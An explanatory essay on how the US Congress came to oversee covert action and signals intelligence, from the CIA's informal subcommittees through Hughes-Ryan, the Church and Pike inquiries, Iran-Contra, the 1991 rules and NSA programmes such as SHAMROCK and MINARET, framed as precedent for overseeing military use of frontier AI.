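# How legislatures came to oversee secret military technologies, and what that history suggests for frontier AI

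## What can a legislature do about a programme it is not allowed to discuss?

Legislative oversight is a legislature's review and control of what the executive does, through information, money, law and publicity. It is hardest when the executive works in secret. Governments developed and used covert action (operations meant to influence events abroad while hiding the sponsor's role), signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and armed drones for years before elected legislators could examine them properly. Legislatures began reviewing a few other secret technologies early, including atomic energy. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are now adopting frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and these older cases are the nearest precedents for how a legislature might oversee that use.

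Most of the history and the most detailed written rules come from the United States. Its Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and does nearly all its oversight through committees.

### What secrecy takes away

An ordinary government programme has many people watching it. If a farm subsidy goes wrong, farmers complain to their representatives, reporters write about it, somebody sues, and voters may eventually punish whoever was responsible. A secret programme gets almost none of this scrutiny. Newspapers can report only what someone leaks. People who suspect that the government has spied on them can rarely prove enough for a judge to hear the case, and the government can ask the court to exclude secret evidence. Interest groups do not form around programmes that nobody has heard of. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities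 of the Intelligence Community* (2019) contrasts intelligence programmes, which have "no natural public constituency", with health care, veterans' services and agriculture.

A few dozen legislators and their staff therefore stand in for the public, but they cannot consult outside experts freely or rally voters, and often they cannot discuss the programme with colleagues. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a senator could in principle read a secret aloud on the Senate floor. But the ethics committees of both chambers may investigate unauthorised disclosures, and a member who made one could expect agencies to be much less forthcoming afterwards.

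### Who may know

The agency that produces a piece of information decides how secret it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) lists three levels, defined by the harm that disclosure would do: "damage to the national security" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a given level, but to see a particular document they must also have a "need to know" what is in it.

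Besides classification levels, agencies can use compartments, which restrict a subject to people on a list, whatever clearance others hold. Much sensitive intelligence is held this way and is called Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). The Pentagon's counterpart is the special access programme, a classified programme with stricter access rules than those for ordinary secret information.

Members of Congress need no security clearance because their election gives them access to classified information. House members swear a secrecy oath once in each two-year Congress; senators do not. Election does not give members automatic access to compartmented programmes, however, and the two branches disagree about who decides whether a member needs to know. Congress claims that right, while the executive says it belongs to the agency where the information originated. *Congressional Oversight of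 Modern Warfare*, by the legal scholars Hathaway, Kuehne and colleagues, draws on interviews with current and former officials and congressional staff. It concludes that the executive wins this dispute because it holds the information.

Congress adds restrictions of its own. When a House member from outside the intelligence committee asks to see its files, the chair, after consulting the senior minority member, may grant full access, partial access or only a briefing, or may refuse. The committee also decides whether the member can bring an aide or take notes. Even a legislator who sits on two committees may be unable to share information from one with the other. After a US drone killed the Iranian general Qassim Soleimani in January 2020, classified briefings to the armed services committee gave Senator Tim Kaine information that bore directly on the debate in the foreign relations committee,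 where he also sat. Hathaway and colleagues report that he could not share it.

The rules are tighter still for staff. Every aide who handles secrets needs a clearance, and executive agencies run the background checks and grant it. ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023) describes "some constitutional tension" in this arrangement. Each House member may have two cleared personal aides, neither of whom may hold SCI access. Senators may also have two, or three if they sit on certain committees that deal with defence, foreign affairs or homeland security. Committee staff fare better, since the chair decides which posts need clearances. POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* (2020) reported that most members had no aide with both a Top Secret clearance and SCI access. A legislator who is not on the right committee may therefore read a highly technical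 document alone in a secure room and have no one on their own staff to discuss it with.

The case for these limits is that each additional reader might leak, and an agency that fears leaks will tell Congress less. One former congressional aide told Hathaway and colleagues that this fear is overblown, because the few members known for leaking do not usually sit on the national security committees. That is one insider's impression, and no public count exists to test it against. Congress did, however, adopt the caps on personal staff itself and could change them. A memo circulated by NPEC, a Washington policy centre, argues that Congress has hampered its own oversight with these caps and that every member should have at least one aide with access to the most restricted material.

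### The tools

A legislature's strongest instrument is its control of money. In Congress, an authorisation act establishes or continues a programme, and an appropriation act provides the funds. For secret programmes, the committees put the details in a classified annex, which members can read in a secure room but which never appears in the printed law. Intelligence agencies may spend appropriated money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorised, with some exceptions, and may not spend any on an activity for which Congress has denied funds. A committee can therefore end a secret programme without discussing it publicly. The exceptions allow the CIA to draw on a contingency reserve, and agencies to move money from one authorised activity to a more urgent one, if they notify the committees. Congress also cannot cut a programme it does not know about, and because the budget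 runs on a yearly cycle, a short, cheap operation may be over before anyone in Congress can refuse it funds.

The second tool is the notification rule, a law requiring the executive to tell named legislators about an activity before it happens or within a set time afterwards. The strictest such rule applies to covert action. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, a federal statute in the U.S. Code, requires the president to first sign a finding, a written determination that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the written finding may follow within 48 hours of the decision, but otherwise a finding cannot approve something that has already happened. Nor can it authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any statute. It must name every government agency that will take a significant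 part and state whether outsiders will too.

The president must then report the finding in writing, before the operation begins, to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1977. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" the president may tell only the Gang of Eight, which is made up of the four party leaders in Congress and the chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of the two intelligence committees. The president must give the eight a written explanation for the restriction, and must tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms. Within 180 days the president must either open the finding to both full committees or explain again why not. The president may also give no advance notice to anyone, but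 must then give the committees reasons and inform them "in a timely fashion", which the statute does not define as a number of days.

The committees have no veto, because another section of the Code, in the text reproduced by PolicyRisk, provides that nothing in the reporting rules requires their approval. Members can object, ask for changes, or try to restrict funding. L. Britt Snider, a former CIA inspector general quoted by the Congressional Research Service, thought this gave them considerable influence. He argued that an administration would "think twice" about overriding the committees because it will want Congress's support if the operation fails or becomes public, and will need the committees' support for funding if it lasts more than a year. His argument applies best to long and expensive operations, and gives much less reason to expect restraint over a single raid.

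Military activities follow different timetables for notifying Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) notes that prior notice, the general rule for covert action, is not typical for the Pentagon. In the table below, "defence committees" means the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

| Activity | Who must hear of it | When |
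|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Intelligence committees | Before it begins |
| Covert action, restricted notice | Gang of Eight | Before it begins, with a review within 180 days |
| Covert action, no prior notice | Intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion", with reasons |
| Other significant intelligence activity | Intelligence committees | Generally within 14 days of a decision that it is reportable |
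| Sensitive military operation, such as a strike on a particular person | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| New special access programme | Defence committees | At least 30 days before it starts |

The requirement in the last row of the table comes closest to a brake on new programmes. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not start a special access programme until it has notified the defence committees and 30 days have passed, which gives members time to object before the programme begins. But the secretary of defense can keep details out of the regular written reports on national security grounds and give them only to the chairs and ranking members, a dozen people at most. An editorial note in the Code records that the requirement for annual reports on these programmes ended in December 2021. In the same month, however, Congress amended the Code's *Programs managed under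 alternative compensatory control measures*, which covers a related type of restricted programme, to bar the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from limiting the defence committees' access to classified programmes within their jurisdiction.

Committees can also ask questions, in closed hearings if necessary, and issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for testimony or documents. The Supreme Court has long treated this power of inquiry as part of the power to legislate. In October 2017, after fighters in Niger killed four American soldiers on a mission that few senators knew about, John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, threatened to subpoena administration officials. Enforcing a subpoena against an unwilling administration is slow because it usually means going to court or asking the Justice Department to prosecute. Requests made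 without a subpoena can also take a long time. In 2018, President Trump issued a classified order that streamlined approval of military cyber operations, and the White House refused to show it to any member of Congress. A bipartisan group from the House Armed Services Committee protested by letter, and an amendment to force disclosure failed. Congress did not see the order until March 2020.

The Senate, though not the House, can use its power to confirm agency leaders as leverage. Senators can question a nominee, extract promises, and delay the vote until the agency produces a document, but they lose most of that leverage once the nominee takes office. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, work year-round. The CIA had no independent inspector general until Congress created the post in 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight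 of Intelligence*. The president appoints the CIA's inspector general, subject to Senate confirmation, who must report to the intelligence committees twice a year and keep them informed of "significant problems and deficiencies". Inspectors and auditors can open files that no legislator would know to ask for, but they cannot order a programme to stop, and much of what they find has already happened.

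A sunset is a date on which a legal power expires unless the legislature renews it. This shifts the burden to the executive, which must ask for renewal if it wants to keep the power. But legislators can't properly judge whether to renew a power unless they know how it is being used. When Congress renewed section 215 of the Patriot Act, a surveillance power, in 2011, most members did not know that agencies were already collecting data in bulk, a former committee lawyer told Hathaway and colleagues. Some members had to fight to get their colleagues access to a document describing the collection, and those colleagues could read it only in a secure facility.

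### Which committee hears about it

The intelligence committees oversee the CIA and the other intelligence agencies. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon and write the annual defence authorisation act. Congress treats that act as a bill it has to pass, so members add new reporting rules to it every year. The appropriations committees fund both the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. The judiciary committees deal with surveillance law and the Justice Department, whose lawyers advise on what agencies may do. The foreign relations committees (in the House, foreign affairs) handle diplomacy and the authorisation of war.

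Which committee learns of a given operation depends largely on whether it falls under Title 10 of the US Code, which mainly governs the military, or Title 50, which mainly governs intelligence. Title 50 also covers the intelligence work of nine parts of the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency. The definition of covert action causes the most trouble, because it excludes "traditional diplomatic or military activities", a phrase that no statute defines. A 1991 congressional report described such military activities as those that a US commander directs, that relate to hostilities under way or anticipated, and that belong to an operation in which the American role is apparent or will be acknowledged. The word "anticipated" can be read broadly. In 2009 a House report complained that the Pentagon was labelling intelligence gathering as battlefield preparation on "the slightest nexus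 of a theoretical, distant military operation", and that the intelligence committees often never saw it as a result.

Suppose an armed drone kills a militant leader in a country where the United States is not openly at war. If the CIA carries out the strike and Washington means to hide its part, the strike is a covert action. The president needs a finding, and should ordinarily have notified the intelligence committees, or at least the Gang of Eight, in writing beforehand. One finding may cover a whole campaign, but the president must then report each significant new undertaking. In judging whether an undertaking is significant, the president must consider whether it "involves significant risk of loss of life".

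If a military unit carries out the same strike under its own commanders, the president needs no finding. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* (2017), the secretary of defense must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after the strike. The Pentagon also gives those committees monthly briefings on counterterrorism. A different set of legislators therefore learns of the same killing, and learns of it afterwards instead of beforehand. The foreign relations committees often aren't told about either kind of strike.

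When the executive chooses which agency will lead an operation, it also chooses who will oversee it, even if military personnel carry it out. Navy SEALs from the military's Joint Special Operations Command carried out the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, but the government ran it as a Title 50 operation under the director of the CIA. According to Hathaway and colleagues, the government notified only the Gang of Eight, not the armed services committees.

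Congress has tried to link its committees through shared membership. The chair and ranking member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, for instance, sit on the Senate intelligence committee without a vote. Opinions differ on whether having so many committees is a weakness. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and proposed a single joint committee, or committees that both authorise and fund. The Congressional Research Service reports that others think spreading the work makes more members of Congress aware of activities the public cannot see. The case of Niger counts against that view. McCain and his colleagues believed that the Pentagon had withheld information from them, but Hathaway and colleagues concluded that officials had briefed Congress on the various American activities there, each as a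 separate package and to different committees. A former congressional aide told them that "no one was in a position to put those pieces together."

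## How did Congress come to oversee covert action?

For 27 years after Congress created the CIA in July 1947, no law required anyone to tell legislators about covert action. The 1947 law did not mention such operations, but it let the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior security officials, give the agency other duties related to intelligence. By 1948 those duties included helping non-communist parties in Italy's elections. Congress wrote today's rules in stages between 1974 and 1991, usually after an operation had become public against the government's wishes.

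### The informal subcommittees

Neither chamber voted on who should oversee the CIA. The armed services and appropriations committees took on the job by default, and each gave it to a small, informal subcommittee. The full committee's chair and senior minority member ran the subcommittee and invited a few colleagues they trusted. In 1953 the Senate Armed Services group had three members. The same people often sat on more than one of these groups. Richard Russell of Georgia, who chaired Senate Armed Services for most of the years from 1951 to 1969, was also on the appropriations committee throughout. Each group had one or two aides. The groups usually kept no transcripts, and because they had nowhere to store secrets, they sent documents and even members' notes back to the CIA, according to Snider's *The Agency and the Hill* (2008), a history that the CIA published.

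The Senate Armed Services group met once in 1951. The Senate Appropriations group met once in 1956 and not at all in 1957. In 1958 the two held a joint budget session off the record, and senators asked nothing about operations or finances, according to the CIA's notes. Contact grew in the 1960s, and CIA officials met the four subcommittees 34 times in 1965, but the Senate Armed Services group did not meet in 1971. The CIA director discussed the most sensitive matters privately with a chairman, often over a meal, leaving little or no record. Snider, who had access to classified files, found no document showing that the CIA told the subcommittees about the coups it organised in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. He thinks their leaders probably heard about the coups afterwards.

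Congress was sometimes more reluctant than the CIA to discuss the agency's work. Walter Pforzheimer, who handled the CIA's relations with Congress, recalled that "we couldn't get them to sit still and listen." In 1956 the Senate debated a proposal by Mike Mansfield of Montana for a joint committee of both chambers with its own professional staff, modeled on the one that oversaw atomic energy. Leverett Saltonstall, a senior member of the existing subcommittees, said CIA officials were willing to talk, but members hesitated to ask about things he personally would rather not know. Russell argued that Congress had to take some of the agency's work on faith. President Eisenhower lobbied against the plan, and the Senate rejected it 59 to 27.

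Even a full briefing did not guarantee scrutiny. In March 1961 the CIA director, Allen Dulles, told the House Armed Services subcommittee about a plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. Members asked how a thousand men could defeat an army of 200,000, and Dulles replied that the landing would set off a general uprising. According to a CIA memo, the subcommittee seemed satisfied. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in April, no uprising came, and Castro's forces beat them within two days. Snider names only one legislator who knew of the plan in advance and objected, Senator William Fulbright. Congress did not change how it oversaw the CIA after this failure, just as it had not after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane a year earlier.

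By the early 1970s the old chairmen were dying or losing influence, and the Vietnam War had brought in younger members who distrusted the executive. In 1973 the CIA's inspector general compiled 693 pages on the agency's questionable activities, which became known as the "family jewels". They described the opening of Americans' mail, drug experiments on people without their knowledge, and dealings with organised crime over plans to kill Castro. Before his confirmation as CIA director, William Colby told four senior overseers about the file. Only Lucien Nedzi, who chaired the House subcommittee, asked to read it, and he took no action. That year, 26 years after the CIA's creation, Nedzi said that the scope of real oversight remained "unformed and uncertain".

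### Chile and the first law

Congress passed its first statute on covert action in response to CIA operations in Chile. In 1970 the Nixon administration had the CIA run a propaganda campaign to stop Salvador Allende, a Marxist, from winning the presidency. When Allende came first without a majority, which left the choice to Chile's congress, Nixon also ordered the agency to arrange a military coup before the legislators could vote. The coup never took place, and Allende became president. Snider found no sign in CIA records that the agency had told the U.S. congressional subcommittees that oversaw it about either effort.

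Chilean officers overthrew Allende in September 1973, and he died during the coup. Michael Harrington, a Massachusetts Democrat, pressed for an inquiry into the CIA's role. In April 1974 Colby described the 1970 propaganda campaign to Nedzi's subcommittee in a closed hearing, and told Nedzi alone about the earlier coup plan. House rules allowed any member to read hearing transcripts, so Nedzi felt bound to let Harrington see this one. Harrington gave the substance to the press, and the story broke in September 1974, a month after the Watergate scandal forced Nixon to resign. For the first time, the CIA appeared to have admitted interfering in another democracy's election.

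Some members wanted to ban covert action, but Congress adopted a milder proposal by Senator Harold Hughes and Representative Leo Ryan, as an amendment to the Foreign Assistance Act. The Hughes-Ryan amendment required the president to approve each covert action personally, by finding that it was important to national security, and to give "timely" notice to the appropriate committees of Congress. In practice these were the armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs committees in each chamber, six in all. The finding also made clear that the president was responsible for the action. When Senate investigators later looked into earlier CIA assassination plots, they found no paper trail showing that Eisenhower or Kennedy had authorised one, although CIA officers believed they were carrying out wishes from the top.

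Both chambers had passed Hughes-Ryan by mid-December 1974, before a better-known revelation about the CIA. On 22 December, Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the agency had spied on antiwar activists and other dissidents inside the United States. President Ford signed the amendment on 30 December. Congress had therefore passed the rule on findings in response to the exposure of a foreign operation, before Hersh's story led to the investigations of 1975.

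The new rule had an effect within a year. In July 1975 Ford signed a finding that increased support for two factions fighting a Soviet-backed movement in Angola, and the CIA briefed the six committees. One was the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which had no legal claim to hear about such an operation before Hughes-Ryan. Dick Clark, a member of that committee, travelled to Africa in August and learned that South Africa's apartheid government was helping one of the factions. After press reports and leaked testimony, Clark proposed an amendment barring money for the operation. Both chambers passed it, and Ford signed it in February 1976. It was the first time Congress had ended a covert action by refusing to fund it.

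### The Church and Pike inquiries

On 27 January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create a special investigating committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. None of the leaders of the old subcommittees received a seat. Until then, with the partial exception of the Watergate inquiries, legislators with questions had called in the CIA director and listened to his answers. Church's staff asked for the agency's files and questioned its officers directly. In 15 months the committee conducted more than 800 interviews and held 126 formal hearings. It also investigated the other agencies, including the National Security Agency for its surveillance of American citizens.

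The committee found that US officials had plotted to kill Castro and the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba, but found no evidence directly linking the CIA to Lumumba's murder. The Ford administration objected on security grounds to publishing these findings. The committee presented its report to a secret session of the full Senate, heard no disapproval, and released it in late 1975. Snider calls this the first time a congressional committee had asserted a right to publish what a president considered classified.

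In its April 1976 final report, the Church Committee counted more than 900 major covert projects and several thousand smaller ones between 1961 and 1975. Three-quarters of them had received no review outside the CIA. The committee thought that covert action had become routine and was often self-defeating, but recommended keeping it for exceptional cases. It also rejected its chairman's description of the CIA as a "rogue elephant", concluding that the agency had sometimes broken the law but had on the whole responded to direction from the executive. If so, tighter discipline inside the CIA would not be enough, because presidents had ordered or encouraged much of what had gone wrong.

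These conclusions rest on incomplete evidence. The committee first asked for data on all covert actions, then settled for an overview and five programmes. It published only one of its six staff studies, on Chile. Its archive became eligible for public release in October 2026, subject to a declassification review. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) directs the CIA to give these records priority and supports using AI tools to speed up the review.

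The House inquiry went badly from the start. Nedzi was put in charge of the committee when the House created it in February 1975. In June the *New York Times* revealed that he had known about the family jewels and done nothing, and his fellow Democrats on the committee rebelled. Otis Pike of New York took over in July and gave himself about six months. He concentrated on whether the intelligence agencies were worth their cost and how well they had predicted events. His staff needed the agencies' reports and the raw intelligence behind them to judge this, and fought the CIA and the White House for access.

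Pike's staff gave the CIA a 338-page draft on 19 January 1976 and one day to comment on it. The committee then approved the report for release without the security review it had agreed to. Its senior Republican took the matter to the House floor, and on 29 January members voted 246 to 124 to block publication. More Democrats than Republicans voted to suppress it. The journalist Daniel Schorr obtained a copy anyway, and the *Village Voice*, a New York weekly, printed it on 16 February. An intensive FBI investigation never found Schorr's source, and the CIA and committee members blamed each other (Johnson 2016, *Congress and the American Experiment in Holding Intelligence Agencies Accountable*).

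Pike's committee agreed with Church's about who controlled the CIA, describing the agency as "utterly responsive" to the president and his national security adviser. It also recommended a permanent House committee and a 48-hour deadline for telling Congress about covert actions. But the broken agreement and the leak had given opponents of oversight their best argument, that Congress could not keep secrets, and the House did not create a permanent committee for another year and a half.

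### Permanent committees

The Senate acted first, voting 72 to 22 on 19 May 1976 to create the Select Committee on Intelligence, with 15 members and authority over the CIA's budget. The Senate designed the committee to avoid the failings of the old subcommittees. The committee's leaders could not also lead a major standing committee, so they would have time for the work. Members could serve for only eight years, so that they would not grow too close to the agencies. Both chambers had dropped such limits by the end of 2004. The majority party could have only one more seat than the minority, whatever its margin in the full Senate, and a vice-chair from the minority would preside when the chair was away. Within two years the committee had a staff of 50.

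As a concession to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the 1976 resolution left it largely in control of intelligence for military operations in the field, as opposed to intelligence for national policymakers. The resolution thus already contained the boundary between military and intelligence oversight that now shapes which legislators hear about a drone strike.

The House followed in July 1977, by a narrower vote of 227 to 171. Its committee had 13 members, nine of them Democrats. The two parties had separate staffs, and there was no vice-chair from the minority. Some Republicans objected to the balance of seats, while some liberal Democrats feared a return to oversight by a secretive few. Speaker Tip O'Neill promised that the committee would be nonpartisan.

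Together the two committees raised the number of legislators with regular access to CIA information from ten or twelve to 28. Both built secure offices and hired staff with intelligence backgrounds to reassure the agencies. They also accepted that the CIA director would tell them soon after the president signed a finding, and that they could object but not veto. Daniel Inouye, the Senate committee's first chairman, asked that notice come "before irrevocable actions are taken", because objections would otherwise be of little use.

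The committees also had to adjust Hughes-Ryan, because it required a presidential finding for every covert action, however small. In 1978 the CIA's deputy director told the House committee that the law had left the agency's capacity for covert action "moribund". Both committees agreed that a president could sign a single general finding for routine, low-risk activities such as countering communist propaganda, with a supporting paper describing them. Riskier operations would need their own findings. This made the system workable, but the committees would often have to judge what a broad authorisation covered.

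### The 1980 Act

Once the new committees were in place, eight committees were entitled to hear of each covert action, which the CIA considered far too many. President Carter's administration wanted fewer, and the Senate intelligence committee wanted the agencies' duties to Congress written into law. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 limited covert action notices to the two intelligence committees. In return, it required intelligence agencies to keep those committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant planned activities and significant failures, and to supply documents on request. Carter's 1978 executive order had already imposed a general duty to keep the committees informed, but a later president could have revoked it without Congress.

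None of the six older committees publicly objected to losing its notices of covert action. Under Hughes-Ryan, the CIA had briefed the foreign relations committee orally and often in little detail, and the few people who heard the briefing could not tell the other members. According to Snider, a former staff director described himself and his colleagues to one researcher as "established eunuchs".

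The Act also let the president tell only the Gang of Eight, an option that grew out of the Iran hostage crisis. Carter had withheld notice of two rescue operations during the crisis until they were over, one that brought six Americans out in disguise and another that ended in a fatal crash in the desert. Most committee members accepted his reasons, but Birch Bayh, then chair of the Senate committee, suggested telling a smaller group in advance next time so that someone in Congress would know. If the president gave no prior notice, the Act required notice "in a timely fashion" with an explanation. It set no deadline and no criminal penalty, and the Reagan administration soon tested both omissions.

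### Nicaragua's harbours

From 1981 the CIA armed and trained the contras, rebel groups fighting the left-wing Sandinista government of Nicaragua. The administration told the committees that the aim was to stop arms reaching guerrillas in El Salvador, but the contras plainly wanted to overthrow the Sandinistas. In December 1982 Edward Boland, who chaired the House intelligence committee, proposed a compromise that barred support "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua". The House passed this first Boland amendment 411 to 0. Reagan could sign it because it allowed aid to continue and prohibited only that purpose. In 1983 the House voted to end the paramilitary aid, but the Senate committee wanted to continue it, and the two settled on a cap of $24 million for the following year.

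Early in 1984 the CIA helped lay mines in Nicaragua's harbours, and on 6 April the *Wall Street Journal* reported its involvement. Barry Goldwater, the conservative Republican who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, wrote a furious letter to the CIA director, William Casey. Casey replied that he had mentioned the mining at two committee hearings. Most members thought the mining was close to an act of war and that a passing mention did not count as notice. On 10 April the Senate voted 84 to 12 to condemn the mining. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the committee's vice-chair, briefly resigned in protest, and Casey apologised.

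Because a finding could be broad, the written agreement that followed, known as the Casey Accords, required each one to come with a "scope paper" that set out the planned activities and weighed the risk of each against the likely gain. The CIA would also tell the committees when it planned a politically sensitive new activity under an existing finding. The committees could now question specific plans, but they still depended on the CIA to report honestly.

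The mining also led Congress to cut off the contras' funding. In October 1984 Reagan signed a second, much stricter Boland amendment, which barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other body "engaged in intelligence activities" from spending money to support the contras' military effort, directly or indirectly. Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action*, a commentary by a former House subcommittee staff director, credits Boland's willingness to work outside his own committee. He worked with the chairman of the foreign affairs committee and arranged a secret session of the House so that every member could learn the facts before the debate.

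### Iran-Contra

The administration responded by moving the operation to the National Security Council staff in the White House, which the committees did not oversee. Beginning in the summer of 1984, the staff raised money for the contras from foreign governments and private donors. A year later, it also became involved in secret arms sales to Iran, in the hope of freeing American hostages in the Middle East. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the staff, used profits from the arms sales to supply the contras.

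In November 1985 the CIA arranged a flight for one shipment of missiles to Iran before any finding covered the agency's role. Its deputy director learned of this afterwards and insisted on a finding. On 5 December Reagan signed one that approved the shipment retroactively, and ordered that the intelligence committees not be told. A second finding, in January 1986, authorised CIA support for further sales and repeated that order. Meanwhile, the committees had noticed that the contras were fighting with weapons that Congress had refused to buy. In 1985 and 1986 they repeatedly asked whether the US government was behind the supplies, and officials repeatedly denied it. Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House committee at the time, later said that North and the former national security adviser Robert McFarlane "lied to me", according to Johnson.

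Events abroad exposed both schemes. On 5 October 1986 Nicaraguan forces shot down a cargo plane carrying ammunition to the contras and captured a surviving crew member. On 3 November a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales to Iran. Three weeks later the attorney general announced that money from the sales had gone to the contras. The House and Senate each set up a special committee. The two committees merged their inquiries, interviewed about 500 witnesses and held 40 days of joint public hearings in 1987. North testified that he and Casey had planned a self-financing organisation to run covert actions around the world without involving Congress. Casey had died by then, and investigators could not confirm North's account.

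The affair showed how much the 1980 Act relied on good faith. Some CIA officers in Central America knew about North's network while briefing the committees on the region, and they dealt with the conflict by trying to learn as little as possible. The Justice Department argued in late 1986 that the phrase "timely fashion" gave the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell Congress. The committees had gone ten months without being told of the Iran findings and could not accept that reading.

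### The 1991 rules

The Iran-Contra committees recommended that presidents notify Congress within 48 hours of approving a finding, with no exceptions. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush both rejected a fixed deadline, and Bush vetoed one version of the reform. Congress and Bush compromised in 1991. For the first time, the resulting Act defined covert action in law and expressly authorised the CIA to carry it out, 44 years after the agency's creation. An administration planning an operation must now take the following steps.

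First, officials decide whether the plan counts as covert action. The definition excludes intelligence gathering and traditional counterintelligence, diplomatic, military and law enforcement activities. A plan that fits one of these exceptions needs no finding, and the later steps do not apply. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of Congress have complained that the Pentagon overuses the military exception.

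The exception for diplomacy has been just as hard to apply. In 1994 Croatia asked the US ambassador whether Washington would object if Iranian weapons crossed its territory on their way to Bosnian Muslims, in breach of a United Nations embargo. The ambassador replied that he had no instructions, and Croatia took this as permission. Both intelligence committees investigated in 1996. The House committee concluded that the ambassador had engaged in traditional diplomacy. The Senate committee disagreed, but could not agree whether a covert action had taken place.

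Two of the requirements for the written finding were a direct response to Iran-Contra. The president cannot approve an operation after the fact, as Reagan did in December 1985, and must disclose any use of outsiders, because North had relied on private brokers and foreign governments. The investigators had also wanted every finding to expire after a year unless the president renewed it, but Congress did not adopt that proposal.

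The president must then notify the committees or the Gang of Eight. For cases without prior notice, the law kept the 1980 Act's requirement to notify "in a timely fashion", the provision most directly at issue in Iran-Contra. A more specific limit was left to a political understanding. The conference report, in which negotiators from the two chambers explained the final text, recorded a presidential commitment to give notice "within a few days". A president who waited longer would have to claim a constitutional power to do so. The committees denied that such a power existed and left the question to the courts.

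The law also requires significant changes to be reported once an operation is under way, which was the idea behind the Casey Accords. The CIA tightened its own reporting after another failure in 1995, when the committees learned that it had known for years of an allegation linking one of its Guatemalan informants to an American's death. From 1996 its departments had to review their operations systematically for problems that the committees should hear about, and the number of notices rose sharply. John Moseman, who had run the CIA's congressional affairs office, told Snider that the notices also protected the agency, because the committees would find it hard to complain later if they had been warned in writing and had not objected.

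### Venezuela

In 2025 President Trump publicly confirmed that he had authorised CIA covert action in Venezuela, then ruled by Nicolás Maduro. Presidents rarely acknowledge such decisions, and Trump gave no details. Just Security listed possibilities ranging from propaganda and cyberattacks to paramilitary raids and payments meant to provoke a coup.

The law entitled the intelligence committees, or at least the Gang of Eight, to the finding, and the committees could also demand further material, including the operation's legal basis. The contents of a finding are secret, so the public could not tell from Trump's announcement whether the committees had received a full account. At the same time, the US military was attacking boats in the Caribbean that it said were smuggling drugs, and many Republicans in Congress complained that they had too little information about those strikes.

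Just Security doubted that the committees would press hard, because Trump's party held both chambers and its members were unusually deferential to him. As models, it pointed to the Boland amendments and to the conditions Congress later put on George H. W. Bush's aid to Angolan rebels. In Nicaragua, and earlier in Angola under the Clark amendment, Congress cut off the money only after newspapers had reported on the operation. Trump disclosed the Venezuelan operation himself, so members who wanted to challenge it did not have to wait for a leak, but they still needed a majority.

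## How did Congress come to oversee signals intelligence?

Congress created the CIA by law, but President Truman set up the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, by secret order in 1952. Few legislators knew anything about the NSA's work until 1975. Three times since then, an investigation or a leak has exposed officials' secret collection of Americans' communications, and within about three years Congress has passed a law that curbed part of the practice and authorised much of the rest.

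### Telegrams and watch lists

The first of these programmes, Project SHAMROCK, was older than the NSA. During the Second World War, censorship gave Army codebreakers access to international telegrams. In August 1945 the Army asked the three main cable companies, RCA, ITT and Western Union, to keep supplying copies in peacetime. The programme had no warrants or basis in statute, and the companies worried about breaking the law. In 1947 the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, assured them that the government would not prosecute them while Truman was in office. His successor repeated the assurance in 1949, and nobody appears to have renewed it after that.

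The codebreakers wanted foreign governments' messages, but they also received Americans' telegrams. In the 1960s the telegraph companies began storing messages on magnetic tape, which the NSA's computers could search for particular names. Near the end of the program, analysts were looking at about 150,000 telegrams a month, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976).

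From about 1960, other agencies supplied many of the names on the NSA's watch lists, asking to see those people's international calls and messages. At first the names were mainly those of Americans dealing with Cuba. In October 1967 the head of Army intelligence cabled the NSA's director for help finding foreign influence behind domestic unrest, and the lists filled with antiwar and civil rights activists. A memo of 1 July 1969, which the Church Committee (1975) printed with its hearings, named this work MINARET and treated it as especially sensitive. Reports went out without the NSA's name on them.

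About 1,650 Americans were on the NSA's MINARET lists between 1967 and 1973, some 450 of them for suspected links to the drug trade. The lists included Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali, Jane Fonda and two senators, Frank Church and Howard Baker, who later investigated the agency. The senators' inclusion did not become public until 2013. No judge had approved any of the names. MINARET ended in 1973, without any involvement from Congress, because the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, told the NSA to stop. The Supreme Court had ruled the year before that the president needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups on national security grounds.

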